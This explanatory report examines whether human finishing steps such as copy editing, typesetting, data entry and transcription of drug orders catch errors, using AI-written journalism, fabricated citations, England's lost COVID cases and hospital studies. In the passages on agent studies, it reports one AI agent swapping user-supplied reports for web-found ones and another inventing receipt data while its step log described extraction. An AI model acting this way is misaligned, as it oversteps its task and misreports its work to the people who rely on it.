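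The closest thing to a measurement of these errors comes from the technology site CNET. In late 2022, it began publishing short financial explainers that its own AI system drafted and its editors expanded and edited. After readers found factual errors in one, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 (53%). Only a few needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording.

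The audit, a designed check, found errors in more than half of the stories that editors had already worked on by hand. The AI system was weak by today's standards, so editors now would have fewer errors to find. But a transposed number still looks plausible, so they may be no better at catching one. Nobody reported how many errors the editors had fixed before publication, so even in this case we know only about the errors they missed.

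Small errors still get through when journalists review AI text. Columbia Journalism Review reports that evening roundups in the Sacramento Bee, written with an AI tool belonging to its owner, McClatchy, have mixed up the days of the week. A proofreader could catch that by checking a calendar. An error in the New York Times was harder to catch. In spring 2026, the paper printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as if it were a quotation, and took more than two weeks to correct it. In the false quotation, he called politicians who switch parties "turncoats", a word he hadn't used. He had criticized them in a real speech, so an editor who knew his opinions would have found the quotation believable.

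### Invented references

References are a useful test of finishing because a person or program has to put them into the publisher's style. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes two large counts of references that AI systems appear to have made up. Topaz and colleagues, writing in The Lancet, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that four large collections of papers may have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025 alone. This estimate covers a different set of papers, so it can't be compared directly with the 4,046.

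Invented references have also become more common in conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in 20 papers (0.28%) at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computer science education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

More invented references will get past copy editors if more reach them, so these increases don't mean that copy editors have become less careful. In computer science, authors tend to prepare the final pages of conference papers themselves, so there may be no copy editor. Journals are more likely to use one, though many have outsourced copy editing.

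The errors a copy editor can notice depend on the task. To format a reference, she puts the authors, year, title and journal in the right order and type style. An invented reference has all of these parts, so she can format it as neatly as a real one. Linking references works as a check, even if nobody intends it to, because she or a program has to find each matching record in a database, and an invented reference has none.

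This check is noisy, however, because real references also fail to match when an author misspells a title or cites an obscure report. *Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspect references by hand and classified only 30 as invented. Its standard was deliberately strict, so a few more may have been false. Still, a copy editor who finds an unmatched reference has good reason to assume a typing error, and if she only leaves out the link, the reference goes to print.

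There are few, if any, published accounts of a copy editor or typesetter discovering invented references in this way. Either it seldom happens or, like other catches by finishers, it usually goes unrecorded. The counts can't be used to tell which, because they include only papers in which the references survived.

Sometimes the reference list contains a more obvious clue. Columbia Journalism Review reports that some citations in a 2026 book by Matt Goodwin, a British political commentator, appeared to have "ChatGPT" in their web addresses. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which checked 50 survey papers about AI, found a reference to a paper by "The AI Guy".

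The same audit found 13 invented references, clustered in four papers, with 11 in just two. Those two papers also had many references with wrong details or only a partial match to a real publication. The papers were preprints, which authors post themselves, so a copy editor may never have seen them. The pattern is still useful to anyone who formats references, because a list with several wrong authors or titles is more likely than a tidy one to include works that don't exist. It's worth checking that every work on such a list exists, as well as correcting the details.

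### Moses and the gorilla

Professionals can miss even a paragraph in which a chatbot offers its services. Psychologists have known for decades that people overlook surprisingly large things when they are looking for something else. In a 2013 study, radiologists carefully searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Most of them didn't notice a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had put into one of the scans.

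A person who lays out a page is in a similar position. She looks for wrong fonts, bad line breaks and text that runs past the end of a column. The chatbot's last paragraph in Dawn may have had none of these faults. Cabanac, by contrast, knew what chatbot phrases look like. Once someone has listed them, anyone can find them with a word processor's search function.

In the Moses illusion, people miss an error of meaning. When experimenters ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Moses is also a biblical figure, so the name fits the question well enough that people answer without correcting it.

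Someone who knows the right name can still read past a wrong one if it belongs in the same sort of story. This weakens one of the better arguments for finishing work, that people who already know the facts, such as the reporters in Bergen, will notice a wrong one without trying. AI systems often make mistakes that fit the story, because they tend to replace a fact with something that commonly appears in similar texts. A summary that names the deputy mayor instead of the mayor is much harder to catch than one that names a film star.

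Neither experiment tested proofreaders or AI text, so they don't show how many errors a finisher would miss. The radiologists were also doing a demanding search, whereas someone trimming an article at least has to follow its meaning. But both experiments are evidence against assuming that people will notice an error just because it was in front of them.

### What a finisher can be expected to notice

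A finisher who has to read the words can reasonably be expected to notice text that clashes with its surroundings, such as a chatbot's remark or a sentence that breaks off halfway. The published cases show that finishers often miss even these errors, and one who handles the text only as blocks on a page can't reasonably be expected to catch them. Contradictions within the text, such as two different dates for the same event, are harder to notice because the finisher must remember the first date when she reaches the second.

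A person doing a finishing step can also catch errors when the task involves comparing the text with something outside it, as processing a payment can. In April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press published an opinion column written with AI under a false identity. Kevin Edwards, the editor responsible, told readers that the column hadn't seemed out of the ordinary. According to Tobitt, he grew suspicious only when the writer sent an invoice with a different name on it. The year before, Wired took down an article by a "Margaux Blanchard" after receiving an unusual request for payment.

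Invoices aren't meant for checking journalism, so these checks were incidental. They worked because the invoice gave the editors a second record to compare with the first. But publications usually pay writers after their articles appear, and in both cases readers had already seen the false work. Wired also admitted that the article had skipped its proper fact-check and a senior editor's review, so the payment request exposed a problem that those checks had no chance to catch.

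An editor or proofreader can't be expected to notice an invented quotation, a transposed number or a neatly formatted reference to a nonexistent paper unless she happens to know it's wrong or has a reason to check the source. Finding another error can give her that reason, but only if she follows it up or reports it. If she corrects it without telling anyone, the next reader may have fewer signs that the text needs checking.

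In September 2026, Science magazine removed an article about the heartbeat and the brain. The writer had impersonated Caroline Williams, a real freelance journalist, and had apparently used AI. Williams, who has seen the original draft, described it as "dry, clunky and badly written", but said that several rounds of editing had made it publishable. The magazine later discovered that two of the quotations came from other writers' published stories. Its editors had fixed the bad prose, which was the part of the article most likely to raise suspicion.

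## Whether handling data and designs reveals more than looking at the result

People who edit prose, as the editors at Science did, mostly deal with the words, but people who finish data and designs have to do more with their material. They sort it, convert it, resize it and try to make it load, and some faults appear only when someone tries to do these things. If errors are just as visible in the finished product, a company can save a good deal of labor by automating these steps and having someone look at the result. That won't work if most errors come to light only during the handling.

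The relevant experiments rarely include a finishing step, but they are still useful because they separate things that happen together when a person works by hand. The person handles every item, sees how the result was produced, and often compares it with something else. Any of these could be how they notice an error.

### Typing the data twice

Researchers commonly check answers typed into a computer from paper forms in one of two ways. The typist can compare her entries with the forms. In double entry, someone types everything a second time and software marks where the two versions differ.

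Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 undergraduates each enter 30 data sheets, randomly assigning them to double entry, checking by eye, or typing the data once. Those who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who typed the data once. Because of these errors, two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistent a questionnaire's questions are with each other. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

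The experiment is good evidence that redoing work finds more errors than looking it over, but it is poor evidence that people notice errors while they work. The students who typed the data once also handled every number, and that didn't protect them from errors. Double entry adds a second version of the data and a program that compares the two cell by cell. If the typist enters 41 the first time and 410 the second, the software flags the cell whether or not she notices the mistake.

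People can also undermine the comparison. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. But whenever its users got something wrong, they had made the two versions match each other, sometimes by putting a new error into the data. Barchard and colleagues recommend directing people's attention back to the original sheets, perhaps by having someone new settle the mismatches. A person tidying an AI-made spreadsheet can make the same mistake when a total disagrees with the column above it, because changing the total is the quickest way to make the page look right.

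In the other two methods in that experiment, people read the data aloud, either alone or with a partner. Reading alone was often much more accurate, so adding a second person doesn't always improve a check.

Professionals seem to gain less from double entry than students do. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) gathered 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled the error rates from most of them. Single entry left errors in 0.29% of fields and double entry in 0.14%, a twofold difference, compared with about 31-fold among the students. The two rates come from different studies, and Garza and colleagues warn that differences in how researchers count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Even so, a company with trained staff shouldn't expect a reduction as large as the students'.

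The highest error rate in the review came from a task that involves closer work with the source. When people read patients' medical records and picked out the values a study needed, they got 6.57% of the fields wrong, more than 20 times the rate for typing data in once. They had to interpret what they read, which gave them more ways to make mistakes. Cleaning data often requires the same sort of judgment.

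Looking at a result works especially badly as a check when the checker already knows what answer to expect. Westbrook (2021) studied 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Many double-checks were "primed", meaning one nurse had told the other what to expect. These checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by a single nurse. Someone who opens an AI agent's finished spreadsheet is primed too, because every cell already contains an answer.

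### What people notice while cleaning data

Cleaning data gives a person more to react to than typing it does. When she sorts a column of prices, the largest and smallest go to the ends, where a bill for $43,100 stands out among bills for $43. When she converts dates, the software rejects 31 February. These steps reveal values that are invalid or look odd beside their neighbors, but an invented amount of $43.10 sorts into the middle, where nothing marks it as wrong.

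How much a person handling data notices also depends on working conditions. *The Data Archive as Factory* describes people who prepare datasets for an archive by following a strict, standardized pipeline at a fast pace, without acquiring substantive skills or having any meaningful involvement in the work. They resist with tactics of their own, but someone who recodes one column after another under time pressure has little reason to ask whether a value makes sense.

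*Data cleaners for pristine datasets*, which draws on fieldwork at a major American social science archive, adds that the archive's procedures hide the cleaning from outsiders but let colleagues see and review it. This review is a designed check, which most finishing work lacks. Neither study reports a catch rate.

Organizations have long been tempted to hand data work to someone else. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who worked on AI in India, East and West Africa, and the United States, in fields such as health and conservation. It describes "data cascades", in which a problem with the data leads to problems downstream. The interviews predate today's AI agents and are best read as history, but they help explain why a company might automate data cleaning early. The work is unpopular, and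 the damage from doing it badly often appears later, in someone else's part of the project.

People who hand over only part of the work can keep some contact with the data. In the 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, one agent failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate to the right files. On a second attempt, a person found and collected the files, and the agent did the analysis. The result was correct, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. This was a single demonstration, but the person who gathered the files at least knew which data went in.

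That knowledge can matter a lot. Another agent in the study had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. The reports were public, so the substitution may have done no harm. If the data had been private, the agent could have produced a report about the wrong numbers, and someone who only formatted it would have had no way to tell.

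### England's lost COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, Public Health England lost track of almost 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests during an automated transfer. Commercial laboratories sent their results as plain text files. Software copied these into Excel templates and uploaded them to a central system, which supplied data to the official dashboards and contact tracers.

*Excel*, a BBC report from that October, attributes the failure to the agency's developers choosing an old file format that holds only about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows (about 46, if the report's figures are right), so a template was full after roughly 1,400 cases and the software left off the rest.

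Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports 15,841 missing cases from 25 September to 2 October, most of them in the last few days. The patients got their results as usual. Fetzer and Graeber's *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021) puts the missing cases at about a fifth of all cases.

A person pasting results into the templates by hand would probably have found the error without looking for it, because she would have reached the bottom of a sheet with results left over and been unable to continue. This is the best argument for handling in this case, but the comparison with automation is rather unfair. Copying thousands of results a day by hand would have added errors and delayed the tracing, and a program that compared the number of cases going in with the number coming out would have found the fault just as surely.

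The published figures did contain a clue. The Eclectic Light Company's *How do you lose 16,000 cases of Covid-19?* (2020) points out that the daily count passed 6,500 for the first time on 24 September, then changed little for a week and was around 7,000 by 2 October. England was well into its second wave, so the count should have kept climbing. The flat line looks suspicious in hindsight, but at the time it could also have meant that infections were leveling off. Because the wrong total was plausible, somebody looking only at the output needed a firm idea of what the number should be to catch the error.

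A diagram of the system might not have helped either. In Parliament, someone challenged Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, to publish diagrams of the government's other data processes to help people find hidden faults. He replied that a file size error "wouldn't necessarily appear on those sorts of flowcharts". Hancock had reasons to discourage the idea, but he was right about the flowcharts. The transfer step existed and was in the right place, but it had a limit that nobody had drawn.

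Accounts differ on what was lost. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* that some data files failed to import, whereas the BBC describes files that arrived without their last rows. Anyone can detect a missing file by counting, but a shortened file is harder to notice because it opens normally and looks complete.

Researchers also disagree about the harm. Findlater and colleagues, some of whom worked for the agency's successor, compared the affected patients with others who tested positive at about the same time. Tracing took six days to complete instead of three. Infections rose among some of the people further down the chain, but hospital admissions and deaths did not clearly differ. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a working paper by Fetzer and Graeber, compares areas of England that had lost many cases with areas that had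 lost few, and links the failure to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 deaths. Comparing areas can pick up infections that tracers never recorded, but it can also pick up differences unrelated to Excel. I would not put much weight on either total.

### Showing people the steps an agent took

A reviewer can also look at a record of how an agent did the work, without doing any of it herself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested whether this helps. Their 20 participants all used AI agents at least weekly. In each session, a participant watched a replay of an agent doing an office task and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

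In half of the 46 sessions, participants had the prompt, a list of the agent's progress and the finished output. In the other half, they could also open a diagram that showed the agent's steps as boxes, with lines between them showing where the data went. Clicking on a box showed that step's input and output. Every replay contained an error, either in the prompt or in what the agent did. The table gives the number of sessions in which participants judged the work correctly.

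| Task and error | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants: agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news articles: prompt mixed up the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Listing books: prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Adding customer reviews: agent didn't filter out the old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

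The diagram helped most with errors in the order or direction of the work. In the news task, a participant could follow the lines and see the wrong articles going to the team's chat. In the book task, one branch was missing.

The error with the customer reviews was harder to catch. The agent read the reviews already in the spreadsheet but never used them to decide which ones were new, so it added every review. Nobody caught this without the diagram, and four out of six people missed it even with the diagram, which showed that the step for reading old reviews wasn't connected to the later steps.

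The diagram made almost no difference for the fictional place because the agent had screened the applicants as asked, and the diagram showed that step. To catch the error, a person had to look at the address and realize that no such place exists in Europe.

How people used the diagram seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Participants who only looked at the output were right in 1 session out of 10. The two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong. Those who looked at both, but separately, were right in 4 of 8. When people compared one source with another, for example by checking the output against the prompt or rerunning a step, they were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Even without the diagram, people who made comparisons were right in 6 of 10.

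The groups are tiny, and the people who chose to compare may have been more careful to begin with. But the result agrees with the double-entry experiments, where the comparison caught the errors. It also fits the account of one participant who wrongly accepted the job applicant task after counting three résumés in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet. The participant likened this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

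Because every replay contained an error, the experiment can't show how often the diagram would lead people to reject good work. It also didn't have anyone do the tasks by hand. A data cleaner might well have caught the repeated reviews without the diagram, because sorting the sheet would have put each one next to its copy. She would probably have just deleted the copies, and the agent would have added them again the next time.

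A diagram can also misrepresent what happened. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a language model drew the diagram from a log of the agent's actions, and the researchers tested this method on the tasks they were going to use. Wang and colleagues had difficulty with a similar method because, when an agent invented data, the description of its steps often repeated the user's instruction. According to one description, the agent wrote a program to extract data from five receipts, when it had actually made up five entries. A reviewer reading that description would have seen the step they expected.

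### From building to reviewing

The freelancers in the 2025 comparison could use any tools, and about a quarter of their workflows involved AI. Most of those who used AI gave it a single step, such as suggesting logo ideas, and otherwise worked much as usual. They were 24.3% faster than people who used no AI. The few who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, and they spent their time reviewing and debugging drafts instead of building.

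The 17.7% slowdown is uncertain. If a quarter of the 48 workflows used AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, the figure is based on only about three workflows. Wang and colleagues add that people who handed over entire tasks tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slow anyway. The result also reflects the AI tools of 2025.

The change in what people did is more convincing. Wang and colleagues compared the steps different workers took on the same task. Freelancers working without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with one another. Those who used AI for single steps shared 76.8% with the group without AI, and those who automated the whole task shared only 40.3%. The last group was so small that its exact figure means little, but the gap is wide.

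The builders had also kept returning to the instructions as they worked, especially on long tasks. They may have forgotten details or wanted to settle what the next step required before starting it. Either way, they compared the job with the request many times. A reviewer who reads the request once, at the end, has a single chance to notice that something in it is missing or makes no sense. Two of the four errors in Wu and colleagues' experiment were in the prompt. Someone who had to post irrelevant articles to her own team's chat, one after another, would surely have started to wonder about the instructions.

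All this concerns time and attention. It doesn't show how many errors each group of freelancers left in the finished work, and a slow reviewer may be thorough.

### Design files and the handoff to production

People miss even visible faults in designs, as the GPT-5 launch charts showed, although looking should work better for designs than for data because a fault like a crooked headline is easy to see. Many design faults are in the file and don't show on screen. A photograph that looks sharp on a laptop may be far too small for a poster, or a headline may be part of the image, so that nobody can correct or translate it. The person who approves the design on a screen won't discover these faults, but the production artist or developer will when she tries to enlarge the photograph or change the headline.

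Wang and colleagues found that the agents of 2025 wrote programs for almost everything, including logos and web pages, and often produced a design without even looking at the result. The researchers attribute the agents' neglect of formatting to this.

Rebuilding a design reveals the faults that get in the way of rebuilding it, but other faults can go unnoticed, as they did before two hotel walkways collapsed in 1981. Before making the steel parts of a building, the fabricator turns the engineers' drawings into shop drawings, redrawing every connection to show how to cut, drill and join each piece.

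In the lobby of the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City, one walkway hung directly below another. The engineers' drawings showed long steel rods running from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one. These rods were awkward to make and install, so the fabricator replaced each with two shorter ones. One hung the upper walkway from the ceiling, and the other hung the lower walkway from the upper one.

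This small change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Suppose each walkway puts a load P on each rod. In the original design, the nut under the upper walkway carries only P, because the lower walkway's weight goes straight up the rod. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the upper one, so the same nut carries 2P.

The engineering firm reviewed and stamped the shop drawings. Its engineers had expected the fabricator to design the connection, while the fabricator assumed the engineers already had. Nobody calculated whether it would hold. The connection failed during a dance on 17 July 1981, and 114 people died.

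Investigators later found that even the original connection would not have met the building code. People had therefore drawn, reviewed, cut and bolted an inadequate connection without noticing the problem. They did learn from working on the design that the long rods were impractical, but their solution made the connection even weaker.

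## What happened to errors when finishing steps were removed

Newspapers and hospitals automated several manual finishing steps decades before anyone used AI to write, and in a few places researchers counted errors before and after. Unlike the experiments on data entry, these cases can show how an organization fares once nobody does the work by hand. The evidence is imperfect because a new computer system usually changed several things at once.

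### Typesetters who typed every story again

Until the 1970s, most newspapers typed each story at least twice. A reporter wrote it on a typewriter, and editors marked changes on the paper. A typesetter in the composing room then retyped the whole story. For much of the 20th century, typesetters used a Linotype, a machine that cast each line in hot metal. Printers made a test print, called a proof, and a proofreader compared it with the edited page. The typesetter then recast any line with a mistake.

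The typesetter and the proofreader, both from outside the newsroom, therefore went through every word shortly before printing. The proofreader was a designed check on the typesetter. It was an incidental check if either of them noticed that the story gave the mayor the wrong first name.

Retyping certainly added errors. *A Method for Analyzing Typewriting and Typesetting Errors* (1961) puts average error rates at up to about 10 per 6,000 keystrokes. A 600-word story takes about 3,600 keystrokes, so a typesetter at the top of that range would add an average of six errors. The paper also found that typing errors often follow a Poisson distribution, a formula for how often unrelated events occur by chance. The probability of an error-free story is then e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of errors per story. With an average of six, only about one story in 400 would have no errors, so a newspaper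 with such typesetters would need proofreaders.

*Telecommunication in the News Industry* is Locke's insider account of the change at the Los Angeles Times. When managers there began looking into computers in 1974, one of their slogans was "save the original key stroke". Retyping introduced errors that cost thousands of dollars in proofreading and corrections, and editors spent hours waiting for new type. In 1981, the newspaper bought the first part of a system that let writers and editors set the type themselves. Locke reports immediate savings in production.

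Locke blames the constant corrections partly on the editorial and production departments sharing responsibility for getting the type right. But he also observes that typesetting had given other people "the responsibility for validating" what a writer had written. After the change, the newsroom had to do that itself. His account is good evidence that retyping was expensive, but it gives no count of errors before or after the change, so it is weak evidence about how accurate the newspaper became.

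Randall's *Effect of Electronic Editing on Error Rate of Newspaper* (1979) found fewer mistakes in spelling, punctuation, sentence construction, hyphenation and typography with fully electronic editing at a North Carolina newspaper. Typesetters copied sentences and seldom wrote them, so the improvement in sentence construction suggests that some of the benefit may have come from editors revising more easily on a screen, rather than from the end of retyping.

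All of these are errors of form. If a reporter typed the wrong name, a good typesetter copied it exactly, and the proofreader found that the proof matched the page. Typo counts can't show how often a typesetter or proofreader questioned the name instead. The newspapers evidently got rid of many typing errors, but nobody knows how many factual errors they stopped catching.

The new equipment could also make mistakes that no typesetter would. In the Christian Science Monitor's *About those spelling errors* (1980), the editors apologized for nearly three dozen misspellings in a housing story published the day before. They wrote that the story had left the newsroom without errors and that, according to their technical experts, the new automated typesetting equipment had "somehow" produced the misspellings. Even at 10 errors per 6,000 keystrokes, a typesetter would have to type about 3,600 words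 to make three dozen errors.

Anyone who compared the printed story with the newsroom's version would have seen the problem immediately. It's unclear from the apology whether anyone read the story after the machine set it, but no one stopped it from being printed.

Newspapers could fix a fault quickly when it was obvious. Time's *The Press* describes a newspaper whose new terminals had a "kill" key that removed a story from the screen and the computer's memory. Stories began to vanish, and the newspaper had to modify the terminals. A reporter will complain at once if a story disappears, but may not find out about a new typo until the next morning.

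### Smaller copy desks and distant ones

Copy editors, who correct the language, question facts and write headlines, outlasted the typesetters, but many newspapers later cut copy-editing jobs or moved the work elsewhere. According to J-Source, a Canadian journalism site, at least six people used to see a story before it appeared in the newspaper, while now three may check it, and sometimes only one person reviews an online story before it goes up.

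Suppose each reader independently catches 30% of the errors that reach them. Six readers would leave about 12% of the errors (0.7⁶), three would leave 34%, and one would leave 70%. Real readers tend to catch the same errors, so the fourth, fifth and sixth probably added less than this calculation implies. Even so, a newspaper might remove several readers who each seem to catch little and then find that many more errors get through.

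Errors seem to have increased at the Washington Post after it cut copy editors. CJR's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009) reports that the paper's full-time copy editors fell from about 75 to 43 between early 2005 and mid-2008. The paper's ombudsman, who dealt with readers' complaints, blamed the cuts for a jump in errors. American newspapers were also losing reporters in those years, and the remaining staff had more to do, so stories may have reached the copy desk in worse shape.

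In the mid-1990s, a few regional newspapers abolished their copy desks and moved the editors to reporting or production teams. According to Poynter (2017), too many mistakes got into print, the headlines suffered, and some of the newspapers soon started rebuilding the desks. The Poynter writer had criticized the experiment at the time and had reason to remember it as a failure. Still, newspapers that had expected to save money by closing a desk would not have paid to rebuild it without some reason.

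Moving copy editing out of the newsroom had less clear effects. Martin and Martins (2016), in a study summarized by the American Press Institute, looked at five daily newspapers that had done this. Four moved the work to a parent company, and the Toronto Star hired an outside firm. They compared the corrections each paper printed in the year before the move and the year after. Corrections rose at the Raleigh News & Observer, fell at the Newport News Daily Press, and did not differ at the Hartford Courant, the Winston-Salem Journal or the Toronto Star.

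The critics mainly feared that distant editors would miss errors that someone who knew the town would catch. If local knowledge had mattered a great deal, corrections should have risen at most of the five newspapers. In total, corrections of numbers fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of dates and times rose from 151 to 178. The rise in date and time corrections fits the critics' fear, since an editor may need to know the town to notice a wrong date for the county fair. The fall in number corrections has little bearing on it, because checking a sum takes no local knowledge.

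Corrections are a weak measure of errors. A newspaper prints one only if somebody notices the mistake after publication and reports it, and an editor decides it deserves a correction. Most typos never lead to one. A newspaper that starts taking complaints more seriously will print more corrections even if its stories contain no more errors than before. Martin and Martins found no sign that the five newspapers had changed their policies, but they couldn't check whether readers had become more or less likely to complain.

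A real decline in the catch rate can also go unnoticed when few corrections are printed. In an invented example, 4,000 errors a year reach a newspaper's copy editors, who catch 70% of them and miss 1,200. After the work moves, the catch rate falls to 67% and 1,320 errors are missed. If one in 20 missed errors leads to a printed correction, corrections rise from 60 to 66 a year. Chance alone could easily produce that difference from one year to the next, so the newspaper would see no effect, even though 120 more errors reached readers.

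The five newspapers also still had copy editors. Their experience is relevant to a company that sends its formatting to a contractor, but it can't show what would happen if nobody did the editing.

### Copying doctors' orders

Hospitals provide better figures because researchers there looked for errors instead of waiting for complaints. In a hospital that used paper, a doctor wrote a drug order by hand, and a ward clerk, called a unit secretary, copied it onto the nurses' medication sheet. The pharmacy supplied the drug, and a nurse gave it to the patient.

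*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) covers 11 units in two Boston hospitals over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked the staff about problems and read patients' records. They found 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have.

| Where the error arose | Errors | Caught before reaching the patient |
|---|---|---|
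| Doctor ordering the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Copying and verifying the order | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Pharmacy supplying the drug | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Nurse giving the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) |

Nurses made 86% of the 91 catches and pharmacists 12%, leaving about two for everyone else, including the secretaries who copied the orders. Leape and colleagues explain that the secretaries had no medical training and often couldn't read the doctors' handwriting. They saw every order, but a tenfold overdose would have looked normal to most of them.

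Copying and verifying added 40 serious errors, and the secretaries who did the copying stopped roughly two at most, which makes the step an excellent candidate for automation. The count may miss some of their catches, since a secretary who asked a doctor about a strange order before copying it might have left no record for the investigators to find. But there would have to be about 20 of these unrecorded catches for each recorded one before the step stopped as many errors as it added.

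In the 1990s, the Brigham and Women's Hospital, one of the two hospitals in the study, had its doctors type their orders into a computer. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) compared the same units before and after. Serious errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. (A patient-day is one patient spending one day in the hospital.)

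Errors fell at every stage, so the end of copying can't have been the only reason for the drop. Kaushal and Bates explain in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* that even a basic system accepts only legible, complete orders in a standard form. A doctor writing on paper can forget to say whether a drug is given by vein or by mouth, but the computer won't accept the order until she fills in that box. The hospital had removed a copying step and also improved the original orders, and the 55% drop doesn't show how much each change contributed.

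Preventable injuries fell much less, by 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88 per 1,000 patient-days, and that difference could easily be due to chance. About 86% of the total improvement came from errors that reached patients but did not harm them. The study included relatively few injuries, so it could have missed a real benefit. Still, a hospital that cares mainly about injuries should treat the 55% with some caution.

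Copying came back at some hospitals. According to Bates, Cohen and colleagues (2001), in *Reducing the Frequency of Errors in Medicine Using Information Technology*, many commercial ordering systems at the time were slow and prone to error, so doctors avoided them and asked nurses, pharmacists or unit secretaries to type in their orders. Most systems also weren't connected to the pharmacy's computer, so somebody had to enter every order twice. Researchers also enter data twice to catch typing errors, but here no program compared the two versions.

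### The potassium chloride screen

A second study at the Brigham found that the new computer system also introduced a new error. The study covered three medical units for four periods of seven to ten weeks, each in a different year. The first period was before the system was installed, and the other three were after, each with a more advanced version. The table shows the number of serious errors that did not injure anyone, with the rate per 1,000 patient-days in brackets.

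| | On paper | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before reaching the patient | 27 (15.8) | 82 (31.3) | 106 (59.4) | 1 (0.5) |
| Reached the patient without harm | 8 (4.7) | 4 (1.5) | 1 (0.6) | 0 (0) |

The rate of intercepted errors almost quadrupled between the first period and the third. Kaushal and Bates attribute the rise to the structure of the screen on which doctors ordered potassium chloride. The drug is a common treatment for low potassium, but too much of it can stop the heart. It accounted for 77 dose errors in the second period and 101 in the third. The hospital then revised the screen, and there were no potassium chloride dose errors in the last period.

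During the third period, three units had 10 to 14 of these errors a week, and people later in the process caught nearly all of them. Fewer patients received a dangerous order than before, even though the computer was helping doctors write more of them. The counts don't identify who caught the errors, but it was probably nurses. In the 1993 study, which included the same hospital, nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors by doctors, and pharmacists caught 8.

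The outcome depended heavily on how good these people were at catching errors. In 1993, hospital staff caught 70% of the wrong doses that doctors ordered. At that rate, about 30 of the 101 potassium errors would have reached patients. These people probably did better because the same mistake kept turning up, so they learned to look for it. Repetition makes software faults easier to learn to catch than human slips, but people who don't recognize such a fault the first time may well miss it every time.

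The hospital expected nurses and pharmacists to question dangerous doses, so this was mostly a designed check, and a much stronger one than a typical finisher provides. But the nurse's main task was to give the drug, and nobody had asked her to test the new software. She found its fault because she handled the orders and knew what a dose of potassium chloride should look like.

The figures also show the danger of counting only escaped errors. Errors that reached patients without harming them fell from 4.7 to 1.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 patient-days, so a manager who looked only at that row would have seen a great success in all three versions. The fault was visible only in the number of errors caught. If the hospital had cut back on checking because so few errors were getting through, it would have removed the people who were keeping that number low.

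Kaushal and Bates write that the fault was easy to correct. Yet it appeared in two measurement periods in different years and was worse in the second. The published figures don't explain the delay. Perhaps the nurses and pharmacists corrected each order and went on with their work, like the nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed, or perhaps they complained and nobody had time to change the screen. Their corrections protected patients but did not fix the fault. To fix it, somebody had to collect the corrections, see that most of them involved one drug, and tell the programmers.

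### Where the person stood in the pipeline

The hospital and the Christian Science Monitor both installed software that made mistakes. The hospital's ordering screen came at the start of the process, and a pharmacist and a nurse still handled the order after it. The Monitor's equipment worked close to the end, and its mistakes reached readers. The 1993 figures show the same pattern for human errors. Hospital staff caught almost half of the errors that doctors made at the start, but only 2% of those that nurses made while giving the drug, when hardly anyone was left to notice them.

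Finishing steps come late, so when software takes one over, few people see the work afterwards. A company that automates the layout of its reports may still need someone to look at the pages, even if the production editor caught very little, because the layout software can introduce errors that the editor never made. This check can be much quicker than the editor's old work. For example, the Monitor's misspellings would have been obvious to anyone who read two paragraphs.

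Another program may be a poor substitute for a human check. Bates and colleagues describe a test in which American hospital pharmacists entered real prescriptions that had each killed or seriously injured a patient in 1998 into their pharmacy computers. About 62% of the systems gave no warning about a dose of vincristine, a cancer drug, for a two-year-old, and 12% failed to flag a painkiller for a patient allergic to aspirin. Pharmacy software may have improved in the quarter of a century since, but a hospital could find out how well its own software works only by testing it on known errors.

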